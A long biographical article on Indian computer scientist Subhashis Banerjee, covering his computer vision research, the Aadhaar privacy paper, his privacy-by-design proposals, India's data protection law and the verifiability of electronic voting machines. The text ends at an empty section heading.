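# Subhashis Banerjee: from computer vision at IIT Delhi to digital governance at Ashoka University

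## Education, posts and research in computer vision

Subhashis Banerjee is an Indian computer scientist. He spent more than three decades at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, where he worked on computer vision, which uses images to recover information about a scene, such as shape, motion or the identity of objects. He published his first paper on the Aadhaar identity system in 2016 and has since also written on data protection, electronic voting and the reliability of machine learning. He is now a professor at Ashoka University in Sonepat, near Delhi.

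Two Indian public systems, Aadhaar and the electronic voting machine (EVM), recur in Banerjee's later work. Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number and links it to the person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, so that an office or a bank can check the person's identity. The EVM records a vote at the press of a button, with no ballot paper. Because voters cannot see what the machine has stored, officials attach a printer, the voter-verifiable paper audit trail (VVPAT), which shows each voter a paper slip recording the vote and then drops it into a sealed box.

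### Degrees and posts

Banerjee's *Bio-Data* lists three degrees in electrical engineering: a BE from Jadavpur University in Calcutta (1982), and an ME (1984) and a PhD (1989) from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. He joined IIT Delhi as a lecturer in December 1989 and became assistant professor in April 1990, associate professor in August 1997 and professor in January 2000. He remained a professor there until August 2023, but spent the two years from June 2021 on leave at Ashoka. He headed the computer science department from 2004 to 2007 and held the Naren Gupta (2004-2006), Microsoft (2010-2013) and Ministry of Urban Development (2015-2020) named chairs.

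He also ran the institute's computer services centre from 2009 until either 2012, according to his bio-data, or 2014, according to his Ashoka University staff profile, *Subhashis Banerjee*. A government-funded project to build cloud computing for universities, which he lists for 2012 to 2016, may explain the discrepancy. According to the profile, his work in the post included networks, IT services and a supercomputing facility that is among the largest in the country.

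### Labelling an image

His doctoral thesis is titled *On Stochastic Relaxation Paradigms for Computational Vision*. Stochastic relaxation is a way of making many uncertain local decisions consistent with each other. A single pixel is ambiguous, since a bright spot may be an object, a reflection or a sensor fault. The method therefore gives every pixel a label, such as "object" or "background", and assigns a number, called the energy, to each possible labelling of the whole image. A data term raises the energy when a label disagrees with the measurement at its pixel, and a smoothness term raises it when neighbouring pixels have different labels. The best labelling has the lowest energy, but trying every labelling is impractical because an image of 100 by 100 pixels with two possible labels has 2^10,000 of them.

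A made-up example shows how the search works. Take six pixels in a row, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The camera reads 0 0 1 1 0 0, and the two white readings are noise. Let the energy be

E = D + 1.2 × S

where D is the number of pixels whose label differs from the reading, and S is the number of neighbouring pairs whose labels differ. Then:

- 0 0 1 1 0 0 (the reading itself) has energy 0 + 2.4 = 2.4
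- 0 0 0 1 0 0 has energy 1 + 2.4 = 3.4
- 0 0 0 0 0 0 has energy 2 + 0 = 2.0

All black is the best of the 64 labellings. But a search that starts from the reading, changes one pixel at a time and accepts only improvements will never reach it, because changing any one pixel of the reading raises the energy by at least 1. Stochastic relaxation sometimes accepts a change for the worse. In the usual version it does so with probability exp(-ΔE/T), where ΔE is the rise in energy and T is a "temperature" that the programmer sets. At T = 1 the search accepts the step from 2.4 up to 3.4 about 37% of the time, and from there it always accepts the step down to 2.0. At T = 0.2 it accepts the uphill step less than 1% of the time. The search therefore starts at a high temperature, where it can move through worse labellings, and then cools. If it cools slowly enough, it almost surely ends at the lowest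 energy, but this takes a great deal of computing.

The weight of 1.2 is an assumption about the world that searching cannot supply. With a weight of 0.9, the reading itself would win with 1.8 against 2.0, and the two white pixels would count as a real object.

The same idea has a probabilistic form, the Markov random field, in which each pixel's label depends on the rest of the image only through its neighbours. Low energy then means high probability, and the task becomes finding the most probable labelling. Banerjee's students stayed with the problem for two decades, but the method changed. G. Sudhir's doctorate of 1994 was still about relaxation algorithms. Chetan Arora's, of 2013, was about graph cuts, which leave nothing to chance. A graph cut treats the pixels as junctions in a network of pipes between two terminals, one for each label, and sets the capacities of the pipes from the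 energy. The cheapest set of pipes that separates the terminals when cut gives the labelling of lowest energy. For energies built from pairs of pixels this works when the energy is submodular, meaning that for each pair

cost(0,0) + cost(1,1) ≤ cost(0,1) + cost(1,0).

The six-pixel example passes (0 ≤ 2.4), so a graph cut would solve it exactly.

However, a rule about what a corner or a texture looks like needs a cost function over a group of more than two pixels, a "higher-order clique". *Generic Cuts* (Arora, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) presented an exact method for such groups and reported that it ran more than ten times faster than rival algorithms that came close to the optimum. The journal account, *Generalized Flows for Optimal Inference in Higher Order MRF-MAP* (Arora, Banerjee, Prem Kalra and S. N. Maheshwari, 2015), puts the worst-case running time at O(2^k n^3) for n pixels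 and groups of size k. The factor 2^k is 16 for a group of four and 512 for a three-by-three patch, so the exact method is practical only for modest groups. *Fast Approximate Inference in Higher Order MRF-MAP Labeling Problems* (Arora, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) reported that existing algorithms could in practice handle groups of at most four, and it presented an approximate method instead.

### Three-dimensional scenes from photographs

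Geometry was the other large part of his research. IIT Delhi's list *Some recent reports/publications* begins in 1995 with a real-time system for detecting collisions and later includes a long series of publications with Sumantra Dutta Roy and Santanu Chaudhury on "next view planning". In this work, a system that cannot identify an object from one view determines where to move the camera next.

The best documented project concerns structure from motion, which recovers a scene's 3D shape and the position of every camera from ordinary photographs. The standard tool, bundle adjustment, shifts the estimated points and cameras until each point, projected back into each photograph, matches its position there. Incremental programs start from two photographs and add the others one at a time. *A Pipeline for Large-scale Structure-from-Motion* (Bhowmick, 2018), a thesis that Banerjee supervised with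 Kalra, describes how these programs fail: errors build up, photographs that share too few points with the model cannot be added, and the result depends on the starting pair. Programs that solve for all the cameras at once need a good first guess, which is hard to get for about 30,000 images.

The remedy of Bhowmick, Patra and colleagues (2017), in *Divide and conquer*, was to cut the problem up.

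1. The program arranges the photographs in a tree, so that each small cluster at the bottom shows overlapping parts of the scene.
2. It reconstructs every cluster separately. It first averages the pairwise estimates of how the cameras are turned and placed, then refines the result with bundle adjustment.
3. It merges clusters up the tree until one model remains, with further rounds of bundle adjustment on some of the merged clusters.

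Merging is the delicate step because two clusters may have no 3D points in common. The program instead uses epipolar geometry, the relation between two views of the same scene, which fixes the rotation between the cameras and the direction from one to the other but not the distance. To recover the scale, it locates a few connecting cameras in both models and compares the distances between them. If two cameras are 3 units apart in one model and 6 in the other, the program doubles the size of the first model.

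Detailed timings exist for the first version of the method, from 2014, which split the photographs with a graph-partitioning algorithm in place of the tree. Bhowmick, Patra and colleagues, in *Divide and Conquer*, compared it with VSFM, a widely used incremental program:

| Scene | Photographs | Photographs placed | New method (minutes) | VSFM (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Rome | 13,783 | 10,534 | 1,297 | could not run on the same machine |
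| Hampi temples, Karnataka | 3,017 | 2,584 | 913 | 9,581 |
| St Peter's Basilica | 1,275 | 1,236 | 124 | 1,395 |
| Colosseum | 1,164 | 1,032 | 110 | 1,403 |

Most of the tenfold gain comes from matching. VSFM mostly had to compare every photograph with every other, because its own shortcut broke the reconstructions, and at Hampi this took 9,522 of its 9,581 minutes. The new method compared each photograph only with the 80 or so most similar. In another test at Hampi, with 2,337 photographs, both programs matched all pairs, and the new method took 2,578 minutes to VSFM's 5,760, a little over twice as fast. Its camera rotations differed from VSFM's by 1.93 degrees on average. This shows only how closely the two models agree, since no survey of the temples existed to check the accuracy of either. The method's robustness is perhaps the stronger result, since it joined two temples at Hampi where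 VSFM had run out of common points and produced a broken model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) soon took the same strategy much further in *Very Large-Scale Global SfM by Distributed Motion Averaging*, proposing a divide-and-conquer scheme for millions of images.

### Hospitals and villages

Banerjee's medical work was with the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in New Delhi and included research on detecting breast cancer. The mammograms measured 3,328 by 4,096 pixels, and the neural networks of the time usually shrank images this large, which erased the fine detail needed to detect a small tumour. In *Ultra-high resolution, multi-scale, context-aware approach...*, Rangarajan, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a standard object detector, YOLO v5, on 839 images containing 393 cancers, using crops from each mammogram at full, half and quarter size. The full-size crops keep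 the detail, while the smaller versions show the whole mass and the tissue around it, where a pulled-in patch of skin may be the only visible sign. The program then combines the boxes it has drawn at the three scales.

At 0.3 false alarms per image, the share of cancers found rose from 61.53% with the plain detector to 87.18% on 79 images with cancers under 1 cm. It rose from 86.44% to 94.91% on screening images from a second AIIMS centre, and from 72.01% to 83.53% on ordinary diagnostic images. The small-cancer set is tiny, the screening set held only 59 cancers, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines. Rangarajan and colleagues measured the gain against their own starting network, not radiologists. It is a good result about resolution, though the detectors are from an earlier generation.

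The other line of research concerned training for neurosurgeons, who need somewhere to practise operating through the nose with an endoscope. The work began with a physical simulator. Vidwan's *Subhashis Banerjee*, an entry in a national database of researchers, records a patent application of October 2014 for a "neuro-endoscope box trainer", with AIIMS and IIT Delhi among the applicants, and in 2016 the team published the design and validation of an open-source trainer. The work then turned to analysing video of endoscopic surgery, the subject of Britty Baby's doctorate under Banerjee (2022). Papers from 2022 and 2023 dealt with scoring a trainee's skill automatically and picking out the instruments in an image.

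Banerjee was part of a team that estimated poverty from satellite images. India takes a census about once a decade, and its health surveys are too sparse to describe individual villages. *Using Satellite Images and Deep Learning to Measure Health and Living Standards* (Daoud, Jordán et al., 2023) examines how much of the missing information satellite images can supply. The team used a Landsat 7 image of 3.36 by 3.36 km for each of about 218,000 villages in six northern and eastern states, which are home to 40% of India's population. They then trained a neural network to predict 16 census indicators, such as electricity, phones and permanent housing, from the images alone.

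The team measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The mean over the 16 indicators was 0.5. Permanent housing, which is more or less visible in satellite images, reached 0.69, and treated water only 0.27. The team then reused the network to predict 93 measures from a national health survey for each district. It beat the usual method, which learns from night-time lights, on 89 of them, and its R² was 0.5 or more on 27. For measles vaccination and anaemia in women, it did worse than guessing the average.

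Predictions across time were poor. A network trained on 2011 data and applied to images from 2001 scored -236 for phone ownership, because phones had spread through villages that still looked much the same from above. Statistical corrections improved the predictions for several indicators, including electricity and cooking fuel. But the corrections use the 2001 census figures, so they offer little help for a year without a census, when a government would most want the method.

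### Kritikal and Vehant

Some of the vision research went into companies. According to Business India's *Vehant steps up the vigil*, two students and five professors at IIT Delhi built a scanner for the undersides of vehicles and in August 2005 founded Kritikal SecureScan, which was renamed Vehant Technologies in 2016. Its first order, in 2007, was for the residence of Karnataka's chief minister. By about 2020 its scanning equipment was installed at 700 sites in India, including Parliament House. Banerjee writes that he is a mentor and former director of Vehant and its sister company, Kritikal Solutions, and that he helped them develop the scanner, as well as cameras that read number plates and detect speeding and red-light violations. Traffic departments in more than 20 cities use these cameras. Vehant Technologies' *Board of Directors* page still lists him as technical advisor in 2026,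 alongside four other IIT Delhi professors.

These are surveillance technologies, and Vehant Technologies' *About Us* advertises "Urban Security, Surveillance, and Traffic Monitoring". A scanner that looks for a bomb under a car does not need to record who was driving, but the number-plate reader described in Intel's *Vehant Technologies* stores the plates it recognises in a database, along with the violations, and lets the operator check them against criteria of the operator's choosing. A city may buy the cameras to fine drivers who jump red lights, but the same records show where a vehicle was and when, so an operator could use them for another purpose just by changing the search criteria. Banerjee lists these products in the same bio-data as his papers on privacy and does not comment there on how the two fit together.

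## From the Aadhaar debate to a design for privacy

Banerjee's writing on public policy is mainly about how to stop people from using data for a new purpose, as the operator of a number-plate database could. He began in January 2016 with a blog post on Free Basics, Facebook's scheme to give Indians free access to a selection of websites. That August he completed a long paper on Aadhaar with the cryptographer Shweta Agrawal and Subodh Sharma, who works on program verification. After that, IIT Delhi's list of his articles, *Commentaries*, includes a piece on the cashless economy in December 2016 and, from January 2017, regular articles in The Indian Express and The Wire.

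No documented account explains why Banerjee turned from computer vision to policy, but in *Privacy and Security of Aadhaar* (2016), Agrawal, Banerjee and Sharma explained why they took up Aadhaar. The system had by then enrolled 1,036 million people. The government had described its security measures but not the threats they were meant to stop, while many critics treated a central store of fingerprints as inherently unsafe. The three wanted to work out how a breach would happen and whether a better design could prevent it. Economic and Political Weekly published a shorter version of the paper in September 2017.

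### The argument of the Aadhaar paper

When a bank or a ration shop verifies someone's identity through Aadhaar, it sends the person's Aadhaar number and, for example, a fingerprint to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the system. UIDAI compares them with its central database and answers yes or no.

Identification finds out who an unknown person is, while authentication checks that a person is who they claim to be. Agrawal and colleagues held that authentication needs a secret and that the person must take part knowingly. A bank may look at an identity document when it opens an account, which they call identity verification, but it needs a PIN before it pays out cash. Fingerprints and irises are not secret, because people leave prints on whatever they touch and a good camera can capture an iris from a distance. A thief can therefore present a copy without the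 owner's knowledge, and the owner cannot change a fingerprint the way they can change a PIN.

UIDAI offered five kinds of authentication. Two used only public information, either personal details such as name and address or a single biometric. Agrawal and colleagues considered these two unsafe without a further check, such as a trustworthy official on the spot. They accepted the other three, which all included a one-time password.

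Their next premise is that the Aadhaar number itself allows records to be linked across organisations. If a hospital and a bank both file their records under it, anyone who obtains both sets can learn that a patient treated for tuberculosis has also missed two loan payments. UIDAI advised each organisation to use its own numbers with the public and keep a private table linking them to Aadhaar numbers. But if two such tables leak, they can still be joined using the Aadhaar number.

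Agrawal and colleagues wanted to reverse the link. UIDAI would issue each person a different number for every domain, such as health or banking, and derive them all from one master number. They left the exact construction open, but a simple version would be

local number = F(K, master number, domain)

where F is a scrambling function and K is a key that UIDAI keeps secret. Without K, nobody can tell that a hospital number and a bank number belong to the same person. With K, UIDAI can still match the records for an approved study of, for example, income and disease. The key is essential. If F were a public function of the 12-digit number alone, an attacker could run all 10^12 possible numbers through it and look for a match.

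This makes whoever controls K very powerful, which is why insider attacks are hard to prevent. An insider attack is the misuse of a system by someone with legitimate access to it. UIDAI already encrypted data in transit, split its database into 100 parts and routed access through a secure device that kept a log. Agrawal and colleagues found this reasonable protection against outsiders. However, UIDAI's programs must routinely decrypt data, so its systems need access to the keys. A few employees acting together could retrieve the keys and read the records of anyone a powerful person wanted to watch. They could also alter records and recompute the codes that would otherwise reveal the change.

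The paper therefore proposes a second organisation outside UIDAI's control. It would hold part of every important key and release it only to programs it had examined and signed. Every inspection of the data would need its approval, and nobody could browse the records by hand. UIDAI would also stop storing original fingerprints and iris scans and keep only irreversible codes derived from them.

Agrawal and colleagues pointed out a hole in this scheme themselves. While a program is decrypting data, the complete key sits in the memory of a UIDAI computer, where a skilled administrator can read it. They surveyed possible defences:

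- Protected areas inside a processor can hide the key from the operating system. In 2018, however, researchers extracted secrets from Intel's version with an attack called Foreshadow.
- Secret sharing splits the database between two organisations so that neither holds readable data.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, but the authors judged it far too slow for general use.

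They did not build or test any of this for Aadhaar. Their conclusion that Aadhaar "can be made safe" is a judgment about what the tools might allow, and they called the work a first-order analysis.

### Replies from the government and the Supreme Court

Banerjee told Agha (2018), in *Insider Leaks Biggest Threat to Aadhaar Data Protection*, that UIDAI first called the paper "too theoretical", though he found the agency receptive on the whole. In January 2018 UIDAI introduced Virtual IDs, temporary numbers that people can generate and use in place of their Aadhaar number. It is unclear how much the paper influenced this. Singh notes in *Virtual ID is a good beginning; much more remains to be done* that the change also followed a newspaper exposé of people selling Aadhaar holders' details over WhatsApp. The measure was weaker than the paper's proposal, under which UIDAI would have issued the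 separate numbers itself. A Virtual ID protects only those who know how to create one, and Banerjee warned that it could become an instrument "only for the privileged".

The government publicly defended Aadhaar by arguing that UIDAI knows very little about anyone. Pandey (2017), who was UIDAI's chief executive, called fears of an Orwellian state unfounded in *Criticism without aadhaar*. At an event that ThePrint (2018) held in Delhi, he described the system as based on "minimum information and optimum ignorance". R. S. Sharma, then head of the telecom regulator, also defended Aadhaar in a published debate, *Aadhaar is very poorly designed*, writing that it "protects privacy by design".

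Privacy by design means building a system so that its structure prevents misuse. Banerjee did not think that UIDAI's ignorance achieved this, because the revealing data is in the hospitals' and banks' databases, which the shared number connects. Because UIDAI does not record why a check took place, a company can also carry out a check for one purpose and use it for another. *Privacy concerns with Aadhaar* (Banerjee and Sharma, 2019) gives the example of the phone company Airtel, which temporarily lost its licence to check customers through Aadhaar in December 2017 over misuse. "Privacy-by-design is not achieved by self-imposed blindness," Banerjee and Sharma wrote. The government's position still has some merit, because a central record of purposes would show which clinics and offices a person had visited, and would itself be worth stealing.

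He was almost as critical of Aadhaar's opponents. In April 2017 he wrote *It's Time to Disentangle the Complex Aadhaar Debate* for The Wire, arguing that an optional Aadhaar would be nearly useless for catching people who claim a benefit twice, and that nobody had shown a loss of privacy to be inevitable. His own list links to three published reactions. That July, in *An argument without Aadhaar*, Banerjee (2017) asked both sides for a threat model, a statement of what a system must protect, from whom and under which assumptions. He also asked what linking Aadhaar added, since income-tax numbers were already linked to bank accounts and large purchases.

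Banerjee was less patient about welfare. In October 2017, news broke that an 11-year-old girl in the state of Jharkhand had starved to death, allegedly because a problem with Aadhaar linking had cut off her family's food rations. In *Aadhaar needs to pass a stringent welfare test*, Banerjee (2017) wrote that Aadhaar had to pass the welfare test "much more crucially than the privacy test".

Meanwhile, the courts were deciding whether Aadhaar was lawful. In August 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. In September 2018 a smaller bench split 4-1 (Tech Policy Press, *Aadhaar's success story deserves a closer look*). The majority upheld Aadhaar but confined it mainly to welfare and income tax, while the dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, found all of it unconstitutional. Both applied a proportionality test, considering whether a measure serves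 its aim, whether a less intrusive one would do, and whether the gain justifies the loss of rights.

Banerjee (2018), in *A judgment without aadhaar*, thought both the majority and the dissent had handled the technology badly. His best example is the error rate of biometrics. At enrolment, UIDAI compares each newcomer with everyone already in the database to catch duplicates. He argued that some false matches are tolerable there because a cheat cannot easily find a stranger whose biometrics match. At the ration shop, the error that matters is a false rejection, which denies food to someone with an unconditional right to it. He therefore found it "baffling" that the majority had let biometric authentication continue. He also complained that UIDAI had offered no controlled measurement of its errors and that the court had not asked for one.

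Another passage is hard to reconcile with the 2016 paper. He wrote that if every organisation deleted the Aadhaar number from its database, someone could still link the records by phone number or personal details, so Aadhaar adds little to the risk. Yet one of the paper's main findings was that a shared number is dangerous, and he would later object to linking Aadhaar to the voter rolls. The two views are compatible only if separate numbers come with a ban on storing the other identifiers, a condition he had set out earlier in 2018.

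In July 2019, Banerjee (2019) wrote in *Where goes Aadhaar?* that parliament had already restored much of what the court had struck down, by providing for the voluntary use of Aadhaar to check the customers of phone companies and banks.

### Who may open a record

Banerjee set out his alternative in a submission to the committee that the government had appointed in August 2017, under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna, to draft a data protection law. In *Authorisation and access control architecture as a framework for data and privacy*, Banerjee (2018) argued that a law which punishes misuse afterwards will often fail, because the victim cannot detect the misuse. Someone who loses a job may never find out that the employer had seen their medical file. Consent is a weak protection too, since people click "I Agree" without reading. He wanted a system that refuses improper requests for data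 as they arrive. He developed the idea in *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020), written with his doctoral student Prashant Agrawal, Sharma, and Anubhutie Singh and Malavika Raghavan of the policy institute Dvara Research.

A hypothetical request for a health record shows how the parts work together. Meena attends a diabetes clinic, and her doctor wants to see the results of blood tests that a state laboratory did last year.

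1. Before anyone asks for anything, a regulator writes the rule: a doctor may read a current patient's test results, for treatment, if the patient has agreed. It puts the rule into a form that computers can check. It also examines the program that displays test results and signs it digitally, so that any later change to the program will show.
2. The clinic's database lists Meena as C-481 and the laboratory's as L-907. Neither contains her name, address or phone number. A heavily guarded central table links the two numbers.
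3. The doctor logs in, and the program sends the regulator's computer the doctor's identity, the number C-481, the purpose and the proof of Meena's consent.
4. The regulator's computer checks that this is the signed program and that the rule covers this doctor, this patient and this purpose.
5. If everything is in order, the central table supplies L-907. The regulator and the laboratory each release their part of the decryption key, and the program displays the results.
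6. The regulator and the laboratory each record the access in a log that they cannot later disown. Meena receives a private message about who read her results and why.

The split key in the fifth step comes from the Aadhaar paper. The 2018 submission requires only that neither the regulator nor the organisation holding the data can access the data without the other.

Steps 1 and 4 let a machine enforce purpose limitation, the rule that personal data may serve only the purpose for which it was collected. An insurer who asks for Meena's results gets nothing, because no rule covers the request, and a laboratory employee who copies the database gets only encrypted files. A researcher who wants to know how blood sugar varies with income could still run a signed program over health and tax records, as long as it returned only averages.

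An insider could still misuse the data in several ways. The doctor could photograph the screen, or look up a neighbour by falsely registering the neighbour as a patient, in which case the message in step 6 may be the only thing that exposes the lie. An administrator might still read the key from memory while the program runs, a weakness that the 2020 paper acknowledges. The paper also treats illegal use of data after it has left the database as a separate problem. Staff at the laboratory and the regulator could also collude. Splitting control helps because an abuser needs accomplices in two organisations, but it helps much less if the same government can give orders to both.

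The design also has practical drawbacks, because the regulator has to examine every program and every request has to wait for the regulator's computer. If the connection fails, the doctor sees no test results, much like the failures that Banerjee condemned in ration shops. A working system would need an emergency route, and people would abuse it. Banerjee suggested building up enough staff and skill by letting private organisations have their own independent data regulators, with a central authority for state bodies such as the tax office. The 2020 paper explores possible designs but does not measure speed or scale, so it does not show whether the system could handle a country's medical records.

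He has kept working on the medical case, giving a talk on health data in 2018, writing a longer paper with Prashant Agrawal, Sharma and Ambuj Sagar in 2021, and contributing with them to a 2023 book on public health and privacy in India. By then the government had created health IDs for many people during Covid vaccination and linked the IDs to Aadhaar. Banerjee also discusses this in *Digitalisation, AI and Society*.

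### Aarogya Setu

The pandemic raised a privacy problem that access control alone could not solve. In April 2020 the government launched Aarogya Setu, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other and GPS to record where. If a user tested positive, health officials could trace people who had been nearby. At the start of May the government made the app compulsory for employees, though it softened the order later that month.

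Banerjee, Sharma and Bhaskaran Raman, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, wrote about Covid apps for The Wire that April. They then wrote an article on the proportionality of Aarogya Setu. IIT Delhi dates it to May 2020 and says it was based on an affidavit supporting a petition in the Kerala High Court. LiveMint published the article in July.

Proportionality is a demanding standard for such an app. The government would have to show that the app finds contacts that ordinary tracing misses, but Bluetooth can detect a phone on the other side of a wall and misses anyone without a smartphone. The government would also have to show that nothing less intrusive would work. That was difficult by late May 2020, because Apple and Google had released a system that used no location data and kept the list of encounters on the user's phone.

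The architecture paper of the same year does not help with either point, because it assumes that a regulator has already established that an application is useful and proportionate. Even if a regulator guarded all location records perfectly, the government might have had no good reason to collect them.

### The data protection law

The Srikrishna committee knew of the Aadhaar paper, since the committee's white paper is listed in IIT Delhi's *Some press coverage of the Aadhaar privacy paper*, but it did not adopt the design. Banerjee (2018), in *Comments on the draft data protection bill*, welcomed the committee's plan for an independent data protection authority and its openness to public comment. He objected that the committee had tried to protect data without first setting a policy on how the country should use data. That December, in his response to the Aadhaar judgment, he added that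 the draft contained no guidelines on controlling access to databases.

The government introduced a revised bill in 2019 and withdrew it in 2022. In June 2023, while it was preparing another, journalists reported a leak of personal data from CoWIN, the Covid vaccination system. Officials responded that some data might have escaped through earlier breaches but that the main database was probably still secure. In *Missing rigour and due diligence*, Banerjee (2023) asked "from what?", returning to the question of the threat model. A database can keep out hackers and still leak its contents through a badly designed service that has permission to query it. He published *Gaps in data protection* in The Indian Express in July, and parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August.

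Most of the Act is still not in force at the end of 2026. When the government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, it delayed most of the duties on organisations until May 2027. The Act relies heavily on punishing violations after they happen, with fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees for failing to protect data. The rules call for measures that resemble parts of Banerjee's proposal, including encryption or virtual tokens, access controls, and logs that organisations must keep for a year. However, each organisation will run these measures itself, and no outside regulator has to approve its programs or hold part of its keys. The government can also exempt its own agencies from the Act on grounds such as state security and public order.

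## Electronic voting and electoral rolls

Banerjee sets a stricter standard for elections than for personal data. His privacy design divides trust between two organisations, but he wants the public to be able to check an election result without trusting anyone, including the makers of the machines and the officials who store them. *Trust and the machine* (Banerjee, 2023) splits this check into three parts: whether the machine recorded the vote that the voter intended, whether that vote reached the final tally, and whether the count is correct.

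Banerjee argues that if someone tampered with India's electronic voting machines (EVMs), voters could not be sure of finding out. He does not claim that anyone has done so. A long record without proven fraud is evidence against tampering, but it does not show that voters could be sure of detecting it. In the same essay, he wrote that the country needs electronic voting, that paper ballots are perhaps far easier to corrupt on their way to the count, and that public confidence in elections has grown since EVMs were introduced.

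### Why testing is not enough

In *Bringing order to the EVM debate*, Banerjee and Sharma (2019) responded to official hacking contests and masked hackers on television. They argued that a voting machine may be hackable even if nobody has hacked it, so its designers have to show that it is sound. This is hard because verifiability requires the machine to record something about who voted as well as the vote, while secrecy requires that nobody can connect the two.

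Testing cannot prove that a voting machine will always work correctly, because the machine has too many possible states to check. A device with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A hidden program could, for example, work correctly in every mock poll and cheat only after a particular sequence of button presses.

Banerjee therefore adopts a rule that the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest calls software independence, which requires that an undetected change in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. In 2019 he and Sharma called it imperative to publish the EVM's full design. By 2023 he thought that demands to publish the source code, though justified, distracted from the main issue, because an EVM with published code would still not be software independent.

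Cryptographic voting systems can meet the rule, but many rely on voters to challenge the machine. A voter can ask the machine to open an encrypted ballot to prove that its contents are right, and then vote with a fresh one. Agrawal, Tomer and colleagues (2019), in *An individually verifiable voting protocol...*, objected that a dishonest machine could cheat selectively, targeting voters who seem unlikely to challenge it. They thought this was a particular danger in societies where many people lack the confidence to question officials.

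In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. Banerjee accepts that cryptographic systems, like EVMs, fail this test. Paper slips come closer to passing it if they are counted.

### The Citizens' Commission on Elections

Banerjee made this case to a wider public through the Citizens' Commission on Elections, a civil society body with no official powers. Activists and former civil servants set it up in March 2020, after disputes over the 2019 parliamentary election. Madan Lokur, a retired Supreme Court judge, chaired it, and Wajahat Habibullah, a former chief information commissioner, was vice-chair. The other members were the retired judge Hariparanthaman, the economist Arun Kumar, the journalist Pamela Philipose, the activist John Dayal and Banerjee, the only computer scientist. He worked on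 the EVM study with Sanjiva Prasad of IIT Delhi, who was the study's mentor.

The Commission took written evidence and held online meetings. Its witnesses included Rivest, the statistician Philip Stark, and Alex Halderman, who had worked on the security of an earlier Indian EVM. It also sent questions to the Election Commission and to the Election Commission's technical advisers and former chief commissioners, and got one reply. It therefore heard mostly from critics, including its own coordinator, M. G. Devasahayam, and Banerjee's co-author Sharma.

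Its first volume, the Citizens' Commission on Elections' *Is the Indian EVM and VVPAT System Fit for Democratic Elections?* (2021), concluded that the system "is not verifiable and therefore is unfit for democratic elections". Lokur, Habibullah and colleagues (2021), in *Citizens' Commission on Elections' Report on EVMs and VVPAT*, set out the technical reasons:

- The voter sees the VVPAT slip for seven seconds but cannot cancel the vote if the slip is wrong.
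- A voter who complains cannot prove it, because the machine may not repeat the error when officials test it.
- The Election Commission says that nobody can rewrite the program in the machine's chip, but the chip in the latest model has rewritable memory. Sandeep Shukla of IIT Kanpur told the Commission that the makers can lock this memory, but outsiders cannot check that they have done so.

The Commission also objected to how few machines officials check against their paper slips. In 2019 the Supreme Court raised the number from one to five per assembly constituency. A report for the Election Commission had argued that 479 machines across the country would be enough, because if 2% were faulty, a random sample of that size would almost certainly include a faulty one. The arithmetic is right, since the chance of missing every faulty machine is 0.98^479, or about 0.00006. But 2% of the country's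 machines is about 20,000, and an attacker would need to tamper with far fewer to win a single seat.

A parliamentary seat covers seven or eight assembly segments on average, so checking five machines in each segment means checking about 38 per seat. If 2% of the seat's machines are faulty, the chance of missing all of them is 0.98^38, or 46%. Lokur and colleagues wanted a risk-limiting audit instead, in which officials count a random sample of slips and keep going until they have strong evidence that a full count would give the same winner. The sample can be small after a landslide but grows as the margin narrows, up to a full count when the margin is one vote.

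Other parts of the report are weaker. Lokur and colleagues cited mismatches between votes polled and votes counted in more than 373 constituencies, the largest being 18,331 votes. The Election Commission later told the Supreme Court that the turnout figures were live estimates and that the final records matched. The report also repeated an allegation that about 2 million EVMs were missing. Such claims suggest tampering, but Banerjee's own argument does not depend on them.

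### The Election Commission's defence and the 2024 ruling

The Election Commission maintains that its machines "cannot be hacked or manipulated", as stated on the *Myth VS Facts* page of the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi. The fullest account of its reasons is in Khanna (2024), the Supreme Court's April 2024 judgment in *Association for Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India*. According to that account, the machines connect to no network. The makers install the program long before anyone knows which candidate will have which button, and software then assigns the machines to polling stations at random. Party representatives watch the mock polls and sign the seals.

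Election Commission officials had also compared slips with electronic counts on 41,629 machines and found one mismatch, which arose because an officer had not cleared the mock votes. If 2% of machines had miscounted, more than 800 of these checks should have failed, so widespread miscounting is very unlikely. The checks are weaker evidence about any single seat. They would also miss a machine that recorded and printed the same wrong candidate, if the voter did not notice.

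The petitioner was the Association for Democratic Reforms, which campaigns on elections. Its *Rejoinder Affidavit on Behalf of the Petitioner* (2023) included a two-page opinion by Banerjee. He argued that a "cancel" button would not help, because voters who cannot trust the first button cannot trust that one either. He said voters should instead take the slip, fold it and drop it into a box in full view of party agents, who could look for an official mark on the outside. The affidavit also contained an interview with S. Y. Quraishi, a former chief election commissioner, who wanted officials to count every slip and said that counting one machine's slips took 20 to 25 minutes.

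The association asked for a return to paper ballots, for slips to be handed to voters, or for a full count of the slips. Justices Sanjiv Khanna and Dipankar Datta refused all three. Khanna wrote that handing out slips would lead to "misuse, malpractices and disputes", and that a larger count would delay results, need twice the staff and risk human error. These are real drawbacks. A risk-limiting audit, which Banerjee had recommended, would avoid much of the counting, but the association had not asked for one.

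The court directed officials to seal the units that load candidates' symbols into the printers and keep them for at least 45 days after the results. It also allowed candidates who finish second or third to pay to have the chips in 5% of the machines checked for tampering, with a refund if any is found. The manufacturers' engineers carry out the check, so it does little to reduce the need to trust the manufacturers. *EVM VVPAT* (2024), from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, dates the procedures for these checks to 1 June 2024. Khanna also asked the Election Commission to consider counting slips by machine, which Banerjee had suggested the previous November. Banerjee returned to the subject in a note of 29 November 2024, *On EVMs and VVPAT*.

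### Five ballots through OpenVoting

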